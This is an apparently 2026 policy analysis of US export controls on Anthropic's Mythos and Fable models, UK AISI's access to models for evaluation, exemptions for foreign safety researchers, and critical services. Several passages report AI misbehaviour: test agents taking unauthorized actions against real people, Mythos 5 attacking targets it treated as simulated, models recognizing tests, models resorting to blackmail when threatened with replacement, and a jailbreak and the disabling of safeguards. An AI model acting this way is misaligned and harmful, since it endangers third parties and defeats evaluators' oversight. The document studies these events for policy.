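CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter didn't order Anthropic to shut down the models for Americans. The episode can therefore look like overcompliance, as when a bank drops a whole country because a few people there are on a sanctions list.

The case for Anthropic is that it had no lawful way to keep serving anyone that evening. Strict liability left no room for honest mistakes, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5 open to a million users who declared themselves American, and 1 percent of them were foreign students or workers who had ticked the wrong box:

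*10,000 violations × $374,474 = about $3.7 billion*

BIS would be unlikely to seek the maximum penalty for every mistake. But Anthropic had about an hour and a half to decide, and it would have been relying on leniency from a government that had already blacklisted it. It would also have known that a self-declaration was unreliable.

The case against is stronger for the days that followed. Some customers already know their employees' citizenship because the deemed export rule makes them check it. Anthropic could have asked federal agencies and defense contractors to certify which of their staff were American and reopened the models to those people. This would have been easiest for Mythos 5 because it had few users. Anthropic restored nobody's access until Lutnick sent his list.

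Anthropic could also have argued, based on older BIS opinions, that the letter restricted only the weights. Few lawyers would have advised this, since Lutnick plainly meant to stop foreign access and the company's executives could have faced prosecution if the argument failed.

Reddie notes in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A shutdown that affects American businesses puts more pressure on Washington than one that affects only foreigners. There is no public evidence that Anthropic acted for this reason, and the short time it had on June 12 is enough to explain its first decision.

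The full shutdown was therefore probably the only safe course on the first night, but it became harder to justify as the days passed. Even then, Anthropic had much the same incentives as the banks that refuse aid payments. A control that applies to everyone of a certain nationality will push any service that doesn't know its users' nationality toward cutting off all of them.

### Export controls as leverage

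Officials have since described export controls as a way to make AI companies cooperate. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the President's executive order of June 2. That officially voluntary process lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

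In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed when asked that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He added that Anthropic had come under the controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

These remarks don't prove that the government invented its security concern in June. It lifted the controls soon after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, as one would expect if the jailbreak was its concern. Michael's account also fits a government that first asked for a fix and used force when refused. But two of Anthropic's three commitments, on future releases and reports of malicious activity, go well beyond the jailbreak.

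The threat of a letter may already be enough to make a company restrict a model. On June 26, the day of the list, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, at the administration's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step. No export control applied to the model, so a foreign user who was left out had no license to apply for.

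## Keeping foreign government evaluators at work

The Commerce Department's June list of trusted organizations included no foreign government, not even Britain's, whose testers had examined an earlier Mythos model that spring. Those testers work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 and that is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has about 100 staff but cannot require developers to hand over models, so its work depends on American companies volunteering them and on the US government allowing it. In September 2026 the US government objected without using an export control.

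### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators need early access to models. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A licensing requirement would make such speed very hard. If Anthropic had needed a license to give AISI a later model, Mythos 5.1, and had applied on the day of its release, September 1, approval would have come on November 2, based on BIS's 2025 average of 62 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so AISI would have had Mythos 5.1 for only one week while it was the newest model.

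An evaluator also uses a model far more heavily than most customers do, because models don't behave the same way every time. If a model completes a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten, a tester who tries once has a 70 percent chance of missing that ability. Trying ten times reduces that chance to less than 3 percent. To be 95 percent sure of seeing something that happens once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 runs. Attacks on safeguards can take even more runs. AISI's staff have used an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gives a forbidden answer. To the developer, this can look a lot like distillation, so AISI needs an agreement that keeps the developer from cutting it off.

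AISI tests models with their safeguards on to learn how hard the safeguards are to bypass, and with them off to learn what someone who bypassed them could do. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can disable developers' cyber classifiers because it is a "trusted testing partner."

Technical detail helps evaluators explain test results. For instance, a model's written reasoning can show why it did something, but developers often don't show customers the full text. AISI gets no information about how companies train their leading models. It would need the weights for some research, such as looking inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test.

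What a control on models would catch depends on whether it covers only weights or also remote access, as the June order did:

| What the evaluator needs | Control on weights only | Control on weights and remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access before release | No license | License |
| High usage limits | No license | License |
| Remote access with safeguards off | No license | License |
| Unpublished technical detail | License if BIS also controls the know-how | License if BIS also controls the know-how |
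| A copy of the weights | License | License |

BIS has neither control in force now, so AISI doesn't normally need a license for remote access. Tests with the model's safeguards off are the most likely exception, because its answers could contain controlled technology, such as how to develop certain hacking tools.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic let test the safety of Mythos Preview. It found that the model was the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed a second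 simulated attack that every earlier model had failed. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck, but luck is less likely to explain the success on the second attack.

AISI presumably also tested Fable 5 and its safeguards before the June launch, since press reports describe Mythos 5.1 in September as the first Anthropic model launched without testing by the institute.

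The order of June 12 must have interrupted this work, since Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night. Being American wouldn't have exempted Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team for attacking safeguards, because he works in London and the letter covered exports to any destination. Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those the restrictions shut out. AISI may have kept access to Mythos Preview, as some American companies did. Neither AISI nor Anthropic seems to have explained publicly what happened to AISI's access during those eighteen days.

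AISI was getting models again by July 8, eight days after the controls ended. That day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it was receiving recent core models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By July 25, AISI was running Mythos 5 with its cyber classifiers off. Anthropic had restored that model only to American organizations at the start of the month, so AISI was probably one of the first foreign users to get it.

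Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days later and rates as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, so whatever stopped Anthropic evidently didn't apply to every powerful American model.

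The European Union, which had also lost its access in June, waited longer. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released the successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have either.

AISI was back in time to test Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its safety tests, has a section on AISI's testing. Developers normally publish these cards at launch, so AISI almost certainly had the model before November 9. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It is less clear whether AISI also tested the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off.

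### The White House request

In early September, British officials feared a "protectionist" shift among American AI companies and suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic hadn't given a reason for withholding the model from AISI. Its launch post, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, said only that the model was available to a set of US organizations and that the company was coordinating wider access with the US government. The government therefore had some say in who got Mythos 5.1, but the post didn't show that US officials had told Anthropic to leave out AISI.

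The suspicion was largely right. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official defended the request to Politico as "our policy with every new frontier model." The stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Both officials were anonymous, but they were on opposite sides of the dispute and agreed that the request existed.

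It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it does, but dates the White House's order to September, and testing before a September 1 release would have had to happen in August. The American official's remark suggests an older policy, but that policy fits the GPT-6 Astra tests only if US testers had already finished with Astra or OpenAI went ahead without waiting.

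Anthropic also had its own reason to be careful. It paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident in AISI's July tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It still allowed some outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports work by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but that work examined how much the model could speed up AI research, not its hacking ability. Pressure from Washington is the likelier explanation for AISI's exclusion, though both reasons may have contributed.

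The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies released on September 22. Kelly (2026) asked both companies for confirmation but got no reply before *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* was published, so it is uncertain whether AISI had access to any of the three models before launch.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed itself after private lobbying by Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two developers immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Mythos 5.2 card, released a month later, includes an AISI section, which suggests that the report was correct, at least for Anthropic.

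### A license exception for friendly governments

If the United States controls models again, BIS could use an existing exception for AISI. License Exception GOV, in 15 CFR 740.11, lets exporters send many controlled items without a license to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use in their own territory. The British government is one of these, and AISI is part of a ministry, so AISI should qualify.

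ENISA probably wouldn't qualify, because the exception defines cooperating governments as national ones and ENISA belongs to the EU. But one part of the same exception covers Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, and the International Atomic Energy Agency when they need equipment for nuclear safeguards. Another covers international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. BIS has thus made exceptions for inspectors before, including some who don't work for any single country, and it could do the same for AI evaluators.

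As written, GOV would be unreliable protection. It doesn't cover every controlled item, and BIS could exclude a new category for models. It would also have done little for AISI in June, because one of the two legal grounds for the letter was the rule on military intelligence users, which allows almost no license exceptions apart from some for the US government. For AISI to keep working under another such order, BIS would have to state in the order that GOV still applies.

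If the United States relied on GOV, it would give up case-by-case review. It couldn't approve AISI but refuse another British agency that wanted the same model for its own hacking operations, unless it limited the exception to safety testing. AISI would lose some flexibility, because a university or contractor that helps with its tests isn't a government agency, so the exception wouldn't cover it.

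### A named list or an agreement

A named annex like the June list would let officials exempt only AISI. The June version also covered the foreign employees of listed organizations, which would suit an institute that recruits internationally. But Secretary Lutnick could remove any name at any time. The approach would also favor evaluators that American officials already know. Japan, India, Canada and Australia also have safety institutes, and each institute would have to persuade those officials to add it.

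Neither a list nor a license exception would have helped AISI in September, because no license was required to give it access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could lawfully have shared the model with AISI but apparently withheld it out of respect for the White House's wishes.

An agreement between the two governments could deal with this problem, because it could limit informal requests as well as licenses. It could set how long the United States may test a model before Britain gets it, what security AISI must have, and who sees the results. But negotiation takes time, and Washington might demand in return that AISI keep embarrassing findings secret. The agreement also might not be binding. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on testing AI models together, and their institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year, but the memorandum didn't prevent the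 request of September 2026.

Britain could also pass a law making tests before release compulsory. Narayan hasn't ruled this out, and Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth." A law would stop a company from skipping AISI merely to please Washington. But if the United States banned the export of a model that Britain required the developer to submit, the company couldn't obey both countries and would probably keep the model out of Britain.

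### Testing in California, or letting the Americans do it

AISI could send its staff to the developer's offices. The weights would stay in the building, and the company could watch the tests and stop them if something went wrong. Testing on site would satisfy a control that applied only to sending weights abroad, but not an order like June's, which covered foreign persons inside the United States. Under that order, a British tester in San Francisco would have needed the same license as one in London. Even under a weights-only control, showing the tester the weights could be a deemed export.

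AISI would also lose some of its independence, because it would have to run its tests on the developer's machines, where the developer could record them and train its next model to pass. Some of AISI's work draws on Britain's national security agencies, which may not want their knowledge of chemical weapons or hacking on an American company's computers.

The remaining option is for the US testing office, CAISI, to examine the model and send Britain the results. This gives Washington the most control because no foreigner has access to the model. But Britain would have to accept American choices about what to test and what to disclose. Britain plans to use advanced AI to protect its ministries from cyberattacks, and a test on American systems might not show how the model behaves on British ones.

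CAISI also has much less money than AISI. It is due to get about $10 million this year, while AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing. The figures may cover different periods, but even if the British money were spread over five years, it would be about $96 million a year. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also thinks AISI has more capacity overall. If CAISI did all the testing, less testing would probably get done.

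The September request was a milder version of this route, in which the US government tests first and its allies test afterward. Whether it leaves AISI enough time depends on how quickly CAISI works. The President's June 2 order allows for 30 days of government access before release. If CAISI used 20 of them, AISI would have ten. If CAISI used all 30, AISI would start testing on the day of release, and any flaw it found would already be in the public version.

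### What AISI found that others had not

AISI's April result was valuable partly because Anthropic couldn't provide it. The company had announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly, which could have been a sincere warning, advertising, or both. An outside government found within six days that the hacking ability was real. The institute also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours this spring, and it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports these problems to the companies so they can fix them.

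Its most original finding came from studying misbehavior in its own tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model seemed to think the situation was simulated.

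They found similar results in models from other companies. A developer can study its own model more deeply than AISI can, but it usually can't get a competitor's model with the safeguards off. An institute that several companies trust can compare their models, which is probably the best argument for keeping it at work.

The record also has weaknesses. Anthropic published its own study of the July behavior the same day as AISI's, so an outside evaluator wasn't the only one able to investigate it. Researchers at Amazon, not AISI, reported the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the June order. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't easily judge how often it finds something new.

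But AISI's absence did leave a gap in September. Anthropic measured severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent for its predecessor but still a high rate. AISI had the experience to check that figure before release but no access to the model.

### The security objection

If an evaluator can switch off a model's safeguards, a hostile government would want to steal that access. Anthropic judged in the chemical and biological risk assessment of its Mythos 5 system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Every organization with such access adds staff who could misuse it and passwords that someone could steal.

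Evaluators can also cause accidents. In 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, AI agents that AISI had given internet access took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

AISI replies that its own security team noticed the problem, stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and published an account a week later. It has asked METR for an independent review and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Staff must now justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer AISI's standard practice.

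This reply is only partly convincing, because the behavior had begun three days before the alert, and AISI admits that it should have reconsidered its approach sooner as models improved. But American companies had similar accidents that summer. OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a test, and a Meta model reached an outside service because a contractor had misconfigured a test. Moving all testing to the United States wouldn't have prevented those accidents, but better containment might have, and Washington could require it of AISI as a condition of access.

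Keeping foreigners out also does little to stop anyone stealing from the developers themselves. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security wouldn't stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Irving isn't a neutral judge of AISI, but a thief would gain more from the model weights on a developer's servers than from an evaluator's password.

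The risk also depends on the kind of access. A developer can log what AISI does through a remote connection and end the connection within minutes, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. There is a good security case for refusing to send weights to London, but a much weaker one for refusing monitored remote access to testers who have tightened their containment.

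## Access for foreign safety researchers outside government

When AISI lost early access to new models, a British minister could lobby the White House. A university laboratory or small nonprofit abroad has no such help and mostly has to use what companies offer the public. If the United States controlled models again and wanted to exempt these researchers, it would first have to decide what counts as safety research.

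### Defining safety research

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition that counts a project as AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment." But an export official can't see what a project is aimed at. A company that trains its model to obey customers more reliably can honestly say it is preventing harm, and so can an army that wants its drones to hit fewer bystanders. In practice, people in the field often use "AI safety" more narrowly and treat work on bias, for instance, as marginal.

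*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes most AI research, which shows what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. A model that passes 99.9 percent of its tests still fails one in 1,000, and safety researchers mainly want to know about those failures. To find them, they have to try hard to make the model misbehave, so their work can look just like an attack.

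Safety research sometimes produces tools that can be used in attacks. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic supports the work as safety research because it warns defenders about what attackers could soon do, but a thief could use the same agents to steal the money.

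### Which safety work also improves models

Some safety work makes models more capable, which export controls try to prevent abroad. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers this risk and three others: cooperation could help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper doesn't rank all the main kinds of safety work, but its analysis suggests a rough order.

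Among types of safety research, training models to follow instructions probably improves capabilities most. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and much more useful. An exemption for this work would cover a large part of what commercial developers do.

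Evaluation methods are somewhere in the middle. A test measures a model without improving it, but testers also look for ways to draw out its best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

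Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify, and Bucknall and colleagues don't assess it. Anthropic's fellows have published a tool that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Knowing why a model fails could help a developer improve it, though interpretability has probably improved models less than human feedback has so far. This research usually requires access to the model's weights, which is a bigger problem for export controls.

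Misuse detection adds little to a model's abilities, since a filter that recognizes hacking requests doesn't make the model better at hacking. The main danger is that someone who knows how the filter works can get around it.

Research on securing model weights adds almost nothing to a rival's AI capabilities. Companies have to keep their own defenses secret, but Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards, as countries do for cryptography. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and preventing an accident in either country made both safer.

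Some people doubt that safety and capability can be separated. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. This doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. But because more capable models tend to do better on those tests, an official shouldn't accept a rising score on a "safety" benchmark as proof that a project is about safety. Bias was among the areas with a relatively low correlation, so an exemption based on the narrower sense of "safety" could leave out some of the least risky work.

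*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that papers on alignment include a short assessment of how someone could misuse the technique. Licensing officials could read these assessments, although researchers would be evaluating their own work.

### Three exemptions and a team in Beijing

Suppose a team at a Beijing university wants to test whether an American model deceives its users. The team gives the model tasks it is likely to fail, then checks whether it admits the failure or claims success. The team has written 200 scenarios and wants to run each one 100 times, for 20,000 conversations. Suppose also that BIS has brought back the June control, so the team needs a license even for remote access, and that the university isn't on the Entity List.

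BIS could define the exemption by activity and let anyone test a model for deception. The Beijing team would qualify, and so would an unaffiliated researcher. But the developer would have to judge whether the team was really testing for deception or collecting answers for distillation. The number of conversations would help a little with that judgment. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The team's 20,000 conversations would be about an eighth of 1 percent of that total.

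Research also changes direction. If the team found deception and wanted to use the conversations to train a more honest model, its work would no longer be testing, and the exemption might not cover it. A developer that faces strict liability for misjudging what the exemption covers would probably refuse the whole project.

Developers can apply an exemption by person or institution more easily, because they only have to check a name. A fairly short list might cover much of the Chinese research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced models and found that 11 groups had written a substantial portion of them. The field has grown since, but a list of a few dozen laboratories would still be manageable.

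It is harder to say which Chinese institutions Washington would accept. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which evaluates models, is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT's tests look for violent content and gender bias but also for threats to "public order and morality." China's main counterpart to AISI is an association that mostly represents the country in international discussions, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear set up to test advanced models. If the list names a whole university, it also covers any department that works for the military, so a university may be a less safe choice than it seems.

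The third option is to exempt a kind of access. BIS could let anyone use the public version of a model remotely, with its safeguards on and the developer monitoring, but still require a license for the weights or for tests with the safeguards off. The Beijing team could then hold all 20,000 conversations without anyone having to decide whether it was doing safety research.

The team would learn less this way, because it couldn't look inside the model and might not see its full reasoning. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of Claude 4.6 in which the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research, which ran them, concluded it had no reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. A team that sees only the final answers might mistake a model that has noticed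 the test for an honest one.

Here is how the three exemptions would treat the Beijing team and three other applicants:

| Applicant | Deception tests exempt | Listed universities exempt | Monitored remote use exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing university team testing for deception | Yes | Only if listed | Yes |
| Chinese AI company testing for deception | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent Canadian researcher testing for deception | Yes | No | Yes |
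| British university team that studies bias and needs the weights | No | Only if listed | No |

Exempting monitored remote use would probably work best for the Beijing team, because the developer can enforce the limits with its own software. But it would narrow the control for everyone, including the foreign military intelligence users the June letter was about, and not only for researchers. A list of institutions makes more sense for the few teams that need the weights or a model without safeguards.

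### What researchers can use today

With no such control in force, the Beijing team would mainly have to get past the companies' own rules.

OpenAI gives researchers credits to use its models, but only if they are in a country the company serves. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the limit is $1,000 per application. At $1 a run, that would pay for about three of the 300-run searches needed to catch a behavior that occurs once in 100 runs. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and then takes another four to six weeks to hand out the credits, so a researcher who applies in January may get them in May. A model can be replaced in less time than that, as Mythos 5.1 was when Anthropic replaced it after ten weeks.

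OpenAI's program covers only models that are already public, and researchers still have to follow the company's usage policy. If OpenAI suspends researchers whose safety tests look like an attack, they have to appeal. Anthropic also offers free credits for safety research, but not access to unreleased models.

The fellowships are more generous. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and gives each about $15,000 a month for computing during a four-month project. But applicants need permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, according to Signpost News' *Applications open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. OpenAI runs a similar fellowship and says fellows won't have access to its internal systems. Fellows in either program also depend on the company they are studying, and more than 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there.

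Researchers who can't join these programs can download an open-weight model and retrain it or remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, an American research group, used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to show that AI can turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users get the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The best open models are expensive to run, though. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class. If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of 19 H100 chips. A laboratory would rent three eight-chip servers, for about $1,150 a day at $2 per chip per hour. Some governments fund computing that academics can share, but researchers usually have to work in the country that provides it. Smaller models are much cheaper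 to run, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models within about a year.

### Why companies exclude users the law allows

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on serving China to companies and other organizations under Chinese control, wherever they operate. The ban covers any business that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries Anthropic does not serve. A safety laboratory in London would lose access if a Chinese company owned 60 percent of it, even if all its researchers were British. If the Chinese company owned 40 percent, the laboratory would probably keep access unless the company controlled it in some other way.

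Anthropic gave its reasons for the ban in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary could pass on what it learned. These companies could also use Claude's answers to train their own models and compete with American developers. The last reason is partly commercial, although the ban also lost Anthropic customers. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

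Banks that refuse aid payments mostly fear penalties, and a clearer license can sometimes persuade them to process the payments. Anthropic also mentions legal risk, but it wants stronger export controls and believes that serving these customers is dangerous. An exemption from BIS would therefore do little for the Beijing team unless Anthropic also made an exception to its own terms.

Anthropic also restricts its grants for scientists, offering selected researchers up to $20,000 a month in credits but excluding applicants from China, Russia and Iran, among other countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*.

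OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either. RTÉ reports that some people there use American chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A university team would find this awkward because it would have to describe its methods when it published. These rules therefore probably discourage honest researchers more than they discourage people willing to open fake accounts.

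Some Chinese researchers have tested American models anyway. According to the newsletter Import AI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, for risks such as deception and self-replication. The laboratory's conclusions were similar to those of Western laboratories.

### Can open models replace closed ones?

The Beijing team could test Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of an American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind. Raschka measured the lag by looking up when a closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

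Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability in October. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests that developers can't see in advance, so open-model developers may be preparing for the public tests. All these estimates exclude models that companies haven't released.

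For many questions about deception, a gap of a few months hardly matters, and an open model may even be better because researchers can look inside it. Some bad behavior also appears in models from different companies. When Anthropic's fellows put 16 leading models in a simulated office and threatened to replace them, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts.

But other findings don't carry over. In another of the fellows' projects, one model passed on a preference for owls to a second model through lists of numbers alone, but only when both had started from the same base model. Researchers might likewise learn little about Claude from testing K3.1 Pro, and a hospital that uses Claude needs to know whether Claude deceives its staff. Researchers also can't study a company's filters on an open model that doesn't have them.

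Chinese developers may stop releasing open models if China's draft export limits end up covering published weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that countries relying on Chinese models are exposed to such a change.

The small gap also weakens the case for controlling closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to harmless users. If he is right, exempting safety researchers adds very little risk. A gap of six months still gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools, but a researcher who asks a monitored model about its own failures does little to shorten that gap.

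### Does sharing safety research help everyone or mainly rivals?

Supporters of sharing point out that an unsafe Chinese model can harm people in any country. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of risky hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Criminals in the United States can download it as easily as those in China. If foreign research helped Z.ai build a model that couldn't assist with a biological weapon, Americans would be safer too.

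Americans can also learn from Chinese research. When the AI agent software OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026, researchers from CAICT and two Chinese universities disclosed a flaw and published a fix, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Singapore Consensus compares this kind of cooperation to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. Its contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba.

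But Z.ai may already know the relevant safety methods. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Users can also remove most safeguards from an open model. Sharing would help most with methods that withstand removal, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which the Singapore Consensus calls the hardest safeguard to remove.

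Opponents' best evidence is human feedback, a safety technique that also made models much more useful. They can also point to the accusations of large-scale copying, which suggest that Chinese companies gain a lot from access to American models. Moonshot disputes this. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese technology commentary, reports that a company representative attributed Kimi K3's progress to its original design. The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro still improved after American companies strengthened their defenses against copying. But Moonshot has an obvious interest in crediting its own design, and the later improvement doesn't show how much copying had helped before.

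Governments can also use safety methods to control speech. The technique that teaches a model to refuse questions about bombs can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. It still opposes stopping the research, because badly aligned models already harm people and more independent models could do much more damage.

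Keeping the knowledge at home may be impossible anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research showing that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China, and that people change employers often. It also reports that companies affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since a company may spend more because the controls have made its work harder.

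The opponents' case is strongest for training methods, which a rival can use directly to build a better product, and much weaker for the Beijing team's deception tests. The team would never hold the weights, and if it published its results, the American developer would learn where its model's answers are deceptive without paying for the tests.

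## Continuity for critical services

A safety researcher who loses a model can usually wait for it to come back, or study another one. An ambulance dispatcher who relies on a model to translate emergency calls can't wait. The same ambulance service might use the model to draft its annual report, and nobody would suffer if the report came out late. Whether a use is critical therefore depends less on the sector than on what happens when access stops:

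*a use is critical if time until serious harm < time needed to switch to a substitute*

The substitute could be a person, an older model or a competitor's model. An organization can make a use less critical by preparing one in advance. Here is how the test might apply to six kinds of service, with rough guesses for the times:

| Service | Example of a use | How soon a sudden loss could do harm | Would an older model do? |
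|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Drafting discharge letters | Days | Yes |
| Utility | Summarizing maintenance records | Weeks | Yes |
| Payments | Spotting fraud as payments arrive | Minutes or hours | Usually, if the bank has tested it |
| Emergency response | Translating a caller's words | Minutes | Yes, if it takes over automatically |
| Software maintenance | Repairing a known flaw | Days | Usually |
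| Cyber defense | Searching code for unknown flaws | Whenever an attacker finds one first | Often not |

Software maintenance and cyber defense belong on the list because the other four services run on software. If the company behind a hospital's records system can't repair a flaw, attackers may use it to break into the hospital's systems, even if the hospital's own staff have never used AI.

### Who depends on American models

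Some of the better evidence comes from British finance. The governor of the Bank of England wrote to Parliament on July 9 that many firms were already using the latest models they could get, for example to strengthen their cyber defenses (Bailey, 2026). He also described banks' dependence on shared technology suppliers. A bank could therefore rely on an American model without knowing it if a company that maintains its software uses one. Bailey didn't estimate how long the banks could manage without these models.

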